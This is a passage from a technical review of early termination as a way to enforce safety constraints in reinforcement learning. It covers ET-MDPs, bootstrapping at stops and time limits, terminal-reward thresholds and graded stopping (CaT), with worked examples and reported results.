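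They measure the saving by regret, the total reward that an agent loses while learning, compared with following the best policy from the first episode. For deterministic tasks, they take from Wen and Van Roy a worst-case regret of 2H|S||A|, where H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Writing |S_c| for the number of forbidden states, they conclude that the ratio between the worst-case regret without stopping and with it is at least

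$$\frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1}$$

A 16-by-16 grid has 256 states. If 100 of them are forbidden, and the agent has four possible moves and episodes of 32 steps, the worst-case regret without stopping is 2 × 32 × 256 × 4 = 65,536. With stopping, 157 states remain and the worst-case regret falls to 40,192, which is lower by a factor of 256/157, or about 1.6. If only 10 states were forbidden, the factor would be 256/247, or about 1.04, so the reduction matters mainly when much of the space is forbidden.

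The ratio of 65,536 to 40,192 compares the worst cases of different tasks, so it does not show that an agent learns any particular task 1.6 times faster with stops. The first figure comes from a task in which every policy is valid, so all 256 states may matter, and the second comes from tasks with 100 forbidden states. An algorithm without stops could also learn to stay out of the forbidden region. However, Sun and colleagues separately point out that a stopped episode takes fewer steps, a saving the ratio leaves out. Regret counts only lost reward, so an agent could have low regret and still enter forbidden states often during training.

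### Why stopping narrows what the agent sees

Stopping an episode sends the agent back to the start, so it sees little of the states further on. If an untrained agent has a 10% chance of hitting a forbidden state at each step, it survives 20 steps in only about 12% of its episodes (0.9²⁰). Sun and colleagues ran a random agent in a small maze surrounded by lava. It roamed widely when the lava had no effect, but stayed mostly near its starting point when touching lava ended the episode. In a more severe case, Chane-Sane and colleagues report that an ET-MDP agent earned no reward on a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms.

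An agent in this position has to apply what it learned near the start to places it has hardly visited. Sun and colleagues tried to help by extending TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as motor commands. One neural network, the actor, chooses the actions. Two others, the critics, each estimate the return that will follow an action, and TD3 uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating the return. TD3 also stores past steps, including those taken by earlier versions of the policy, and learns from them repeatedly.

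Sun and colleagues added recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and keep a summary of it. These networks compress the states, actions and rewards of the last few steps into a short list of numbers, the context, which the actor and the critics receive along with the current state. The idea comes from meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Sun and colleagues treated different starting states as different tasks.

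In a maze where every episode began at the centre, context TD3 did much better than plain TD3. The agent needs only its current position in this maze, not a memory of the past, so Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to better generalisation. That is plausible, but the context may also make TD3 a stronger learner, since it improved results on 13 of the 16 standard control tasks they used to test learning efficiency in ordinary MDPs.

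The context cannot replace the running cost either, because a summary of the last few steps cannot record how often an agent touched a hazard over an episode of 1,000 steps. Even a longer memory may not be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) found this for a related problem, in which an outside observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, becomes more likely to stop the agent as unseen costs build up. They prove that the best policy needs only the state and the accumulated cost, and they train a model to estimate those costs from when stops do and do not occur.

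They tested this in a driving game with rewards for overtaking, in which a simulated passenger disliked collecting coins. An agent that received the estimated running cost averaged 8.7, against 5.3 for a standard agent. An agent with a recurrent network could in principle have worked out the total from its history, but scored only 3.4. The researchers then asked five people to mark where they would have ended the ride, and trained a model on 512 of these stops to simulate the passenger. With this passenger, the agent that received the estimated cost scored 8.3, the standard agent 4.9 and the recurrent agent 5.0. Other parts of the method also affect the comparison, including a change in how it discounts future rewards. Removing that change lowered the score in the first test from 8.7 to 6.9, still about twice the recurrent agent's.

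### What the ET-MDP experiments tested

The mazes of Sun and colleagues measured 16 by 16, and an episode lasted at most 32 steps. The agent started in the centre and had to reach a point on the right-hand edge without touching lava. It received +30 for every step at the goal and −0.1 for every other step. The terminal reward was −10. Each method had ten attempts at an easy and a hard version:

| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
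|---|---|---|
| Context TD3 on the ET-MDP | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| CPO | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| TD3 | 2/10 | 2/10 |

CPO, or constrained policy optimisation, restricts each policy update so that the policy's estimated cost stays within the tolerance. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight of a penalty on cost during training. Ten attempts are few, but gaps of 10 to 4 and 8 to 0 are unlikely to be luck. They show that context TD3 as a whole works well in these mazes, but not how much of its success came from stopping, because its underlying learning algorithm also differs from those of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. TD3 reuses old experience, while the other two learn mainly from what the current policy has just done.

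Three further tasks had a tolerance above zero. In PointGoal, a simulated point moves towards goals among hazards, with a tolerance of 25 per episode. CarGoal replaces the point with a car and raises the tolerance to 50. PointGather has a tolerance of 0.1 bombs. In the main experiments, Sun and colleagues stopped episodes at the first cost rather than at these limits, and used a terminal reward of −1. They call this a tightened approximation, because any policy that never incurs a cost also satisfies a tolerance of 25 or 50.

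Context TD3 achieved the best combination of high reward and low cost on all three. This is good evidence for stopping an episode at the first cost in tasks that an agent can complete without incurring any, but it isn't evidence about stopping at a total cost of 25 or 50, where a policy that ignores the running total is most likely to go wrong.

On CarGoal, the researchers also compared the tightened version with an agent that saw its remaining tolerance and the number of steps left. The tightened version had a lower cost, as expected, but also earned more reward. A stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, since every policy that satisfies it is also allowed under the looser one, so the advantage must come from easier learning. A likely reason is that the agent can easily link a stop at the first contact to the action that caused it, whereas with a stop at the fifty-first it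 also has to learn that the previous fifty mattered. This single comparison on one task does not establish that tracking the remaining tolerance is generally worse, and tracking it helped on Sootla and colleagues' double pendulum.

Sun and colleagues give an example in which the tightened version fails. An agent starts inside a rectangle surrounded by a costly strip and must reach a goal outside. With a tolerance of 1, it may cross the strip once. If the episode ends at the first cost, the agent never gets past the strip and cannot learn what to do beyond it. The puddle robot would have the same problem if a line of puddles ran from wall to wall. The effect is milder in the original room, where stopping at the first puddle rules out the middle route and leaves the long one, for a return of 10 instead of 11.

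The locomotion tasks isolate the effect of stopping more clearly, because the same algorithms trained with and without stops. A simulated hopper, walker and humanoid had to move forward without falling, which is a loose constraint. Sun and colleagues trained TD3 and context TD3 on these tasks without the usual bonus for staying upright. Both algorithms learned to move when a fall ended the episode, but neither did when the episode continued. With stops, context TD3 learned faster than TD3. The comparison measures how quickly an agent learns something it already has reason to do, not whether it will give up reward to stay safe.

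Sun and colleagues also write that their method solves a problem with Lagrangian methods, which violate constraints during training. Stopping limits the cost of each training episode, but the agent still learns from violations. If an episode ends at the first cost, each such ending is a violation. Shorter episodes also mean that more of them fit into the same number of training steps. In a million steps, an agent that first touches a hazard after 50 steps on average goes through 20,000 episodes and commits 20,000 violations. If every episode ran for 1,000 steps, at most 1,000 episodes could contain a violation, though each might contain dozens of contacts. Whether stopping reduces the harm then depends on whether the contacts or the restarts do more damage.

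In 2022, Sun and colleagues presented the approach again in two NeurIPS workshop papers, *Constrained MDPs can be Solved by Eearly-Termination with Recurrent Models* and *MOPA* ("a minimalist off-policy approach"). Both still use the ET-MDP and combine a recurrent network with learning from stored experience.

### Stopping at the stated tolerance

*On-Policy Algorithms*, from the safe reinforcement learning software library OmniSafe, later tested early termination at a tolerance above zero, using a cost limit of 25 on 14 simulated tasks with 10 million training steps each. The tests combined early termination with PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that learn from the current policy's experience, and did not use the context model. The table gives the mean return and, after the slash, the mean cost for five of the tasks.

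| Task | TRPO with stopping | CPO | TRPO without any constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,053 / 0.4 | 3,099 / 14.1 | 6,027 / 933 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,332 / 0.0 | 6,465 / 0.2 | 8,681 / 718 |
| CarGoal1 | 22.1 / 18.0 | 25.5 / 43.3 | 36.6 / 55.6 |
| CarButton1 | 4.3 / 25.0 | 0.8 / 37.9 | 22.0 / 343 |
| PointGoal2 | 8.6 / 25.0 | 2.5 / 40.8 | 25.6 / 202 |

On the ant and humanoid tasks, the agent learned to almost always stay under the speed limit, with only slightly lower return than CPO. It had an incentive to do so, because an episode in which the ant exceeded the limit at every step would end after about 25 of its 1,000 steps. On CarGoal1, the agent also stayed within the tolerance, unlike CPO.

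In the last two rows, TRPO and PPO with stopping each had a mean cost of 25.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00 on five of the eight navigation tasks. Trained policies do not hit a limit that precisely on their own, so the stop probably remained active during evaluation and cut off every run at 25. If so, these costs do not show whether the policies are safe without the stop, and CPO, whose mean cost was above 25 on all eight navigation tasks, had no such cut-off to limit its cost.

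On both CarButton1 and PointGoal2, the agent trained with stopping learned to collect more reward before using up its tolerance, but not to finish the episode within it. Unconstrained TRPO earned a return of 22.0 on CarButton1 at a cost of 343. If its reward and cost built up evenly, a cut-off at a cost of 25 would leave it with a return of about 1.6, while TRPO with stopping earned 4.3 before the same cut-off. On PointGoal2, the corresponding returns are 3.2 and 8.6. If the stop stays in place after training, the agent keeps to the limit but often halts before its work is done. If the operator removes the stop, the agent continues after using up its tolerance, in situations where it never had to act during training.

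## What the learner is told when an episode is stopped

Stopping an episode changes an agent's behaviour only if it lowers the returns the learning algorithm uses. This depends on how the training software records the end of the episode and how the terminal reward compares with the rewards the agent would otherwise have collected.

### True ends and time limits

Many learning algorithms, including TD3, do not wait for an episode to finish. After a step, they move the estimated value of the current state towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This use of an estimate in place of rewards not yet observed, known as bootstrapping, makes sense only if more rewards could have followed. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use two versions of the target y for a step that brings reward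 r and leads to state s′:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time has run out} \end{cases}$$

Using the second version at a safety stop cancels the stop's effect on learning. With a stop at the second puddle and a terminal reward of 0, the puddle robot's short route has a return of −4, compared with 11 for the middle route. But the second puddle is two steps from the goal, so the algorithm may estimate the value of being there at −2 + 20 = 18. If it bootstraps, it adds this 18 to the return and values the short route at 14, the same as if the robot had not been stopped. The agent then prefers the short route, and its episodes keep ending at the second puddle. Even if no episode continues past the stop, a neural network can still estimate 18 by generalising from dry squares that are also two steps from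 the goal.

Time limits usually call for the opposite treatment, in which the target still includes the value of the steps that would have followed. Walking has no natural end, but designers cut training episodes off after, say, 1,000 steps to give the agent more varied experience. Suppose a walker earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so that walking forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The correct target for the last step before the cut-off is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. An algorithm that treats the cut-off as a true end uses a target of 1, the same as for a fall.

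Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper in episodes of only 200 steps. When the algorithm bootstrapped at the time limit, the agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) reports similar gains with TD3, especially on two simulated robots that often reached the time limit.

Some time limits are part of the task. The puddle robot has only 12 steps, so its last step is a true end. The agent must then be able to see how much time is left, as the puddle robot can, because otherwise the same state sometimes ends the episode and sometimes does not. A true end also teaches the agent that nothing afterwards matters. When Pardo and colleagues gave the hopper 300 steps and showed it the remaining time, it learned to jump forward just before the end, though it would have fallen on landing. A real robot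 would still hit the floor, so a designer should treat a time limit as a true end only if what happens afterwards is harmless.

Gymnasium, a widely used software interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks, has separate signals for termination and truncation. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) define termination in *Gymnasium* as an end that depends on the state the agent has reached, after which the value is 0. Truncation ends the episode because time has run out, and the algorithm then uses its estimate of the final state's value. OpenAI Gym, the older library that Gymnasium replaced, did not clearly separate the two.

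A safety stop should count as termination. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping whenever an episode ends for a cause outside the environment, which could include an operator's stop button, but the treatment should depend on whether the stop should count against the agent. If the operator stops a robot because it has exceeded its tolerance, the target must exclude future rewards. The target should keep them if the operator is only ending a shift, because otherwise the agent loses value for something it did not cause.

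| Why the episode ended | Signal | Target for the last step |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reached the goal | Termination | r |
| The robot exceeded its tolerance | Termination | r + r_e |
| The task allows no more time | Termination, with the time left in the state | r |
| The designer limits training episodes | Truncation | r + γ v̂(s′) |
| The operator stopped for an unrelated reason | Truncation | r + γ v̂(s′) |

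### Agents that seek the stop

Even with the correct target, an agent can learn to prefer a violation. Early in training, before the puddle robot has found the goal, wandering for all 12 steps gives it a return of −12, while entering the second puddle at step 4 gives −4 + r_e. If r_e is above −8, the violation gives the higher return, because stopping avoids eight more penalties of −1. The robot may then keep entering the puddles and never learn that reaching the goal is better, since its episodes end after four steps and reaching the goal within the tolerance takes at least nine.

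A much weaker condition is enough to make the best policy the right one. The return from the violation, −4 + r_e, only has to be below the middle route's 11, so any r_e below 15 will do, even a bonus of 10 for breaking the limit. The proof by Sun and colleagues is about the best policy, but an agent that has not found that policy can compare only the ones it has tried.

In general, if each step brings a penalty of ρ, the episode has H steps and the agent can get itself stopped at step h, then wandering beats the violation only if

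$$r_e < -\rho\,(H - h)$$

In the mazes that Sun and colleagues used, even a stop at the first step would let the learner avoid only 3.1 in step penalties, so their terminal reward r_e of −10 was low enough to make stopping early worse than continuing. If an episode had 1,000 steps with the same penalty of 0.1 per step, and a violation could occur at step 50, stopping there would avoid 95 in penalties, so r_e would have to be below −95.

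Positive rewards give the agent a reason to avoid being stopped, since each stop makes it lose the reward it could still have collected. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows this pattern for idealised agents, which seek their own termination when rewards are negative and avoid it when rewards are positive.

Experiments on imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, show both effects. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared always-positive, always-negative and neutral rewards. With positive rewards, the agents never learned the task and every episode ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task with several possible endings, they produced shorter episodes than neutral rewards but fewer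 successes. A safety stop adds another way for an episode to end.

One common remedy is a survival bonus, a constant reward for each step before the episode ends. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to walk, uses one to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. Reda and colleagues tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, with ten training runs each, and excluded the bonus from the final scores. A bonus of 1 worked best by a clear margin. The walker fell forward when the bonus was too small and stood still when it was too large.

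A survival bonus, unlike a lower terminal reward, also changes the returns of policies that never break the limit. With a bonus of 2 per step, the puddle robot earns a net +1 for every step. Its best policy is to spend extra steps on dry squares and reach the goal at step 12, for a return of 32, compared with 29 for taking the middle route directly. A bonus suits walking, where longer episodes are better, but not tasks that the agent should finish quickly.

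### When the failure comes long after the mistake

The puddle robot's supervisor stops it at the moment of its mistake, but a car that enters an icy bend too fast may slide for many steps before it hits the barrier. Discounting then makes the crash penalty count for less at the point where the driver could still have braked. The proof by Sun and colleagues does not address this problem because it does not discount rewards.

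Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, work out how large the penalty has to be. They consider deterministic systems in which the agent must never enter a set of failure states, and entering one ends the run. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. Outside it, failure is certain, and they assume that it comes within T steps. Writing p for the penalty, which corresponds to −r_e, they reach the threshold as follows:

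1. Outside the kernel, the agent earns at most M per step, where M is taken here to be zero or more. It then pays p, which discounting reduces to no less than γ^T · p. The value of being outside is therefore at most M(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) − γ^T · p.
2. Inside the kernel, the agent can secure a value of at least v.
3. A step that leaves the kernel may bring up to d more reward than a step that stays inside.
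4. Leaving is worse than staying if d plus γ times the value outside is less than γ · v.

Solving for p gives

$$p > \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[\, M\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{d}{\gamma} - v \,\right]$$

The first term in the brackets can never exceed M/(1 − γ), but the factor 1/γ^T grows exponentially with the time to failure. Suppose the car earns 1 per step at speed, even while sliding, and can count on only 0 if it drives safely. Then M = 1, d = 1 and v = 0, and the penalty must exceed these values:

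| Steps from the start of the slide to the crash | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 50 | 68 | 2,147 |

With γ = 0.9, rewards more than a few dozen steps away have little effect, so only an enormous penalty can influence the decision to brake. A designer can also raise γ or impose the penalty sooner. If the episode ended 10 steps into the slide instead of at the crash, the penalty threshold for γ = 0.9 would fall from 2,147 to 23.

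The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a smaller one may also work. Designers can rarely calculate the smallest penalty that works, because they seldom know the boundary of the viability kernel. In theory, they can choose a very large penalty without changing the best policy's return, because that policy never incurs it. In practice, Massiani and colleagues warn, very large penalties can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. The extra violations that Sootla and colleagues saw with penalties of 10,000 and above are consistent with that expectation.

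The result also requires a tolerance of zero. If the designer allows some risk, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. In that case a fixed penalty fails in the same way as it did for the coin toss between the short and long routes.

### Agents that keep some randomness

Soft actor-critic and related algorithms give the agent a bonus for its policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. A parameter called the temperature, α, sets the size of the bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier analysis to this case. With this bonus, the best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the value of taking that action. This probability is never zero, so no finite penalty rules out unsafe actions completely.

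A large enough penalty can still push the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level, but the penalty has to be larger at higher temperatures. Suppose an agent has one safe and one unsafe action, and the penalty makes the unsafe one worth 5 less. At a temperature of 1, the agent picks the unsafe action 0.7% of the time. At a temperature of 5, it picks it 27% of the time, and the gap in value would have to grow to 25 to bring this back to 0.7%.

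When the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action in every viable state is safe. Always choosing that action after training therefore gives a safe final policy, even though the agent kept sampling unsafe actions during training. In experiments, the researchers trained pendulum and hopper agents without disturbances, then added random noise to their actions in 100 test episodes per temperature. Agents trained at higher temperatures avoided failure under stronger noise, but the hopper moved more slowly.

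### What a harsher terminal reward costs

In a deterministic task, lowering r_e below the threshold should leave the best policy unchanged. In practice, Sun and colleagues found that lower terminal rewards led to slightly lower costs and returns. They tested different values of r_e on PointGoal, CarGoal and PointGather, using both plain TD3 and the version with a context model, and warn that too low a value makes the agent over-cautious.

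A likely reason is that an agent in these tasks risks a violation whenever it passes close to a hazard, because the environment varies from episode to episode and the agent adds noise to its actions while it learns. A lower r_e therefore makes a longer but safer path more attractive, as with the puddle robot's risky seven-step route, so the designer has to tune r_e like any other penalty.

### Keeping rewards non-negative

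Some methods cut future rewards only partly. In CaT, a violation multiplies the reward for the current step and all later ones by 1 − δ, where δ is the termination probability. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, published in October 2026, points out that this factor shrinks penalties as well as rewards. Suppose a robot earns 1 for its task in one step and loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. A violation with δ = 0.25 changes the total to −1.5, so the robot loses less on that step by breaking the limit. This is likely to happen in practice, because forceful movements use a lot of power and also tend to exceed limits on torque and speed.

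The paper's rule is that every part of the reward must be zero or more. The designer adds a reward of exp(−ψ/μ), where ψ is power use and μ sets the scale, instead of subtracting a penalty for power use. For the robot's legs, μ is 450 watts, so the reward is 1 at zero power and 0.37 at 450 watts. Scaling down a reward that is never negative cannot raise the return, so a violation by itself no longer benefits the learner.

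The rule is stricter than it needs to be. If G is the return from the current step onwards, a violation changes it to (1 − δ)G, which is an improvement only if G is negative. A reward that includes some penalties is therefore safe as long as the remaining return stays positive. The rule also doesn't solve every problem the paper attributes to penalties. One of these is that the penalty vanishes at δ = 1, so the agent has no reason to limit its power use during the violation. A positive reward also vanishes at δ = 1, which leaves the agent just as indifferent to its power use.

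The researchers support the rule with this argument but did not test it by experiment. They trained policies with and without particular limits, all in simulation, but did not compare positive rewards with penalties. The results from imitation learning and the two-legged walker support the general concern about negative rewards, but they also show that positive rewards can make an agent stall. The lunar robot had little reason to stall. Its episodes lasted a fixed 10 seconds, so it could not gain by delaying the end, and the weights allowed at most 1.55 per second for being stable, smooth and economical, compared with up to 5 for reaching the target.

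### Symptoms to look for in training

An episode can be short because the puddle robot reached the goal or because it was stopped for a violation, so the training log should record separately how many episodes ended at the goal, at a violation and at the time limit. A simple test of the software is to feed it one step that ends in a violation and check that the target is r + r_e, with nothing added for the next state.

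*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that can reveal whether a learning algorithm favours long or short episodes regardless of the rewards. In both tasks, the agent can move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one task, so the agent should continue, and −1 in the other, so it should stop. An algorithm that succeeds at only one of them may have this bias.

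| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes become very short while the return rises, for example from −12 to −4 | Step penalties make the stop attractive | Lower r_e below −ρ(H − h), or remove the step penalties |
| Return and length fall together, for example from 11 to −4 | The algorithm bootstraps past the stop, or the penalty comes too late for a short-sighted agent | Mark the stop as termination; raise γ or impose the penalty sooner |
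| The agent survives but barely moves | The terminal reward is too harsh, or the survival bonus or the temperature is too high | Raise r_e towards the threshold; reduce the bonus or the temperature |

Frozen behaviour can also come from a badly handled time limit. When Pardo and colleagues trained a hopper without discounting and without showing it the time left, it stayed in place and collected its survival bonus. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues found that some hoppers trained at high temperatures also stood still, which kept them from falling, but they did not complete the task.

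## Graded stopping when a hard stop prevents learning

A hard stop can teach an agent only if the agent sometimes gets through part of an episode without a violation. Solo-12, the four-legged robot that Chane-Sane and colleagues trained in simulation, probably almost never did at first. The researchers limited the torque, speed and acceleration of each of its 12 motorised joints, the force under each foot, collisions and the style of the gait, with more than 60 constraint terms in all. An untrained policy moves the joints almost at random. Even if each of 60 terms stayed within its limit at 95% of steps, independently of the others, all of them would do so at only about 5% of steps (0.95⁶⁰).

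If any violation cuts off all reward from that step on, nearly everything the robot tries at the start scores zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish small violations from large ones. This would explain why the agent with the hard stop earned no reward, though Chane-Sane and colleagues offer it only as a possibility and did not test it separately.

They also built this baseline themselves, adding a hard stop to their own method to make it resemble the ET-MDP. The baseline has no terminal reward, tolerates no excess on any of the 60 terms, and lacks the context model that Sun and colleagues used. The result is therefore evidence against stopping at the first violation of any one of many limits. An ET-MDP with a tolerance above zero would at least let the robot take some steps before the episode ends.

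### How constraints as terminations works

CaT replaces the all-or-nothing stop with a termination probability δ that grows with the size of the violation. The program computes δ for every step as follows:

1. Measure how far each constraint i is over its limit. This excess, c_i⁺, is 0 if the constraint holds.
2. Divide the excess by c_i^max, a running average of the largest excess of that constraint in recent batches of training data, and cap the result at 1.
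3. Multiply by p_i^max, the highest termination probability that the designer allows for that constraint.
4. Take the largest of these numbers over all constraints.

In symbols, with τ between 0 and 1 setting how slowly the running average changes:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right), \qquad c_i^{\max} \leftarrow \tau\, c_i^{\max} + (1-\tau)\max_{\text{batch}} c_i^+$$

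Solo-12's torque limit is 3 newton metres. Suppose one joint applies 4 newton metres, an excess of 1, when the largest recent excess was 4 and the ceiling p_i^max is 0.25. The torque constraint then contributes 0.25 × 1/4 = 0.0625. At the same step, a foot lands with a force of 60 newtons, 10 over its limit of 50. The largest recent excess for this constraint was 100 and its ceiling is 1, so it contributes 1 × 10/100 = 0.1. δ is the larger of the two contributions, 0.1.

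Dividing by the largest recent excess puts newtons and newton metres on the same scale. It also makes the same excess count for more as the robot improves. Once the largest torque excess has fallen from 4 to 2, an excess of 1 contributes 0.125 instead of 0.0625. Taking the maximum prevents 60 small violations from adding up to a near-certain stop. The drawback is that the smaller of two violations has no effect on δ. In the example, the torque excess could rise from 1 to 1.6 and δ would stay the same.

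The ceilings separate hard constraints from soft ones. Chane-Sane and colleagues set the ceiling at 1 for knee and body collisions and for the force under the feet. For all other constraints, the ceiling rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Even under a hard constraint, a robot whose foot lands slightly too heavily loses only a small part of its future reward.

With a low ceiling at the start, the agent still takes some later rewards into account when it violates a constraint. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no violations, rewards matter over roughly the next 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. If a soft constraint is always at its ceiling of 0.05, each step multiplies the weight of later rewards by 0.99 × 0.95, and the horizon shrinks to about 17 steps. It would be about four steps with a ceiling of 0.25 and zero with a ceiling of 1.

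Chane-Sane and colleagues also trained a version that graded every violation by size but gave all constraints a ceiling of 1. It earned no reward either, so grading by size was not enough without the low ceilings.

CaT needs only two changes to PPO. After each batch of experience, the program multiplies every reward by 1 − δ. It then stores δ in the field where training software normally records 0 or 1 for whether the episode has ended. The target for a single step becomes

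$$y = (1-\delta)\left[\,r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s')\,\right]$$

Scaling the target by 1 − δ leaves it unchanged when δ = 0 and makes it zero when δ = 1. This has the same average effect as stopping at random, so the program never draws a random stop. The paper's pseudocode and objective both use 1 − δ, although one sentence describes multiplying the rewards by δ. The rewards must be non-negative, because shrinking a negative reward could benefit the agent.

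### The puddle robot with graded stops

The puddle task's reward of −1 per step breaks that rule, so this version keeps only the +20 for arriving and uses a discount factor of γ = 0.9 to favor shorter routes. Each puddle square ends the episode with probability δ. The expected return of a route with n steps and k puddle squares is then 20 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − δ)ᵏ.

| δ per puddle | Short (6 steps, 2 puddles) | Middle (9 steps, 1 puddle) | Long (10 steps, dry) |
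|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.25 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.7 |

The long, dry route beats the short one when (1 − δ)² is less than 0.9⁴, so δ must be above 0.19. At δ = 0.25 the long route is best, but the short route still scores 6.6. A robot that has so far found only the short route can therefore learn that crossing the room is worthwhile, whereas at δ = 1 it would learn nothing from that route.

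The middle route is not the best for any value of δ. Each puddle multiplies the return by the same factor, which subtracts a fixed amount from its logarithm, so the graded stop fails here for the same reason as a fixed penalty per puddle. It would work if δ applied only to the second puddle, and the middle route would then be the best once δ exceeded 0.27. However, the termination probability would have to depend on how much of the tolerance the robot had used. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a rule based only on the current state and action cannot reproduce such a budget in every task.

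### Results on robots

Over four training runs on flat ground in simulation, CaT earned an average reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit an average of 0.5% of the time. N-P3O, a comparison method that adds penalties for constraint violations to PPO's objective, averaged 593.2 and 8%. These gaps are large compared with the variation between runs. However, the researchers reproduced N-P3O themselves, and it had trouble converging until they turned two of the gait constraints into rewards.

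They then trained policies for rough ground and ran them on a real Solo-12. One version rewarded the robot for following the commanded speed, and another counted failing to follow it as a constraint violation. Both switched off the limits on gait style on uneven ground, while a third version kept them on everywhere. Each success rate for an obstacle is based on 40 attempts, ten by each of four trained policies.

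| | Speed as reward | Speed as constraint | Style limits always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, walking forwards | 100% | 97.5% | 50% |
| Stairs, walking sideways | 42.5% | 85% | 40% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 95% | 30% |
| Platform as high as the robot's body | 77.5% | 85% | 17.5% |
| Average success | 79.4% | 90.6% | 34.4% |
| Time above the torque limit | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

With speed as a reward, the robot often stayed in front of the sideways stairs, where it could keep within its limits by not climbing. When speed was a constraint instead, standing still also reduced future reward, so the robot could no longer avoid penalties that way, but it exceeded its torque limit more than three times as often. The third column shows the problem with incompatible constraints. A robot cannot keep its body level while climbing a platform, so a level-body limit on that obstacle penalises success. The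 hardware trials show that CaT policies can work outside the simulator, but they did not include N-P3O or a hard stop, so they do not compare CaT with other ways of enforcing the limits.

Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, used CaT only to make robots step more gently while imitating recorded motions. The limit on ground force was 1.5 times body weight for a simulated humanoid and 25 newtons for Solo-12. Compared with training without CaT, training with it reduced the time above the limit in all six settings tested, by factors of 4 to 36. On the humanoid, for example, that time fell from 0.72% to 0.02% with one imitation method and from 1.44% to 0.32% with another.

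Falls, which the researchers had not constrained, did not follow this pattern. In the first of those two humanoid comparisons, the fall rate rose from 0.02% to 0.34%. They reported the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse. On the real Solo-12 robot, they described the CaT policies as generally less aggressive, but reported only tracking errors and falls, not forces.

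### What graded stopping optimises

Chane-Sane and colleagues start from a limit on how often the robot may violate each constraint, but their algorithm has no mechanism to enforce a chosen limit. Milosevic and colleagues proved that such methods instead solve a problem with a limit on the probability of survival. In their framework, stochastic decision horizons, each step has a continuation probability α, which corresponds to 1 − δ in CaT. The reward r becomes αr, and the discount factor γ becomes γα.

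These two changes are equivalent to a game of chance. A run ends at a random moment T, with a probability of 1 − γ at each step. At every step up to and including T, the agent survives with probability α. If it is still alive at T, it receives the reward for that step, and otherwise it receives nothing. Writing B_T = 1 for an agent that is alive at T, the constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[B_T\, r(s_T, a_T)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(B_T = 1) \ge \rho$$

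The designer's limit, ρ, is a minimum probability of surviving to a random time T, which is a weaker requirement than safety throughout an episode. With γ = 0.99, T is 99 steps on average. An agent that is safe for 500 steps and then certain to fail still has a 99.3% probability of surviving to T, because T rarely exceeds 500 steps.

To enforce a particular ρ, the designer can weight survival by a Lagrange multiplier η. Milosevic and colleagues prove that for any fixed η, the problem reduces to the original one with η added to the reward at every step. The survival bonus that designers give walking robots is therefore a multiplier of this kind. One multiplier is enough for any number of constraints, because they all act through the same α.

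If η stays fixed during training, the designer learns the policy's survival probability only afterwards. The same is true of CaT's ceilings, because they set how strongly violations count rather than how many are acceptable. In this respect, graded stopping is more like a penalty than a tolerance. Milosevic and colleagues describe a way to adjust η towards a chosen ρ but leave a full test of it to future work.

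The distinction between an absorbing state and virtual termination leads to two algorithms. They differ when learning penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, a common way to keep learning stable or behaviour varied. In AS-SAC, which builds on soft actor-critic, termination sends the agent to an absorbing state, where it makes no further decisions and the penalties end. VT-MPO uses virtual termination, in which the agent loses its future rewards but keeps acting, so the penalties continue in full. It builds on MPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Neither version resets the simulator at a violation.

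Under the absorbing-state meaning, an agent incurs more charges the longer it survives. A constant part of the charge therefore affects how attractive survival is, although ordinary soft actor-critic can ignore it. Milosevic and colleagues give an example in which omitting this constant changes the best policy.

### Why survival does not control average cost

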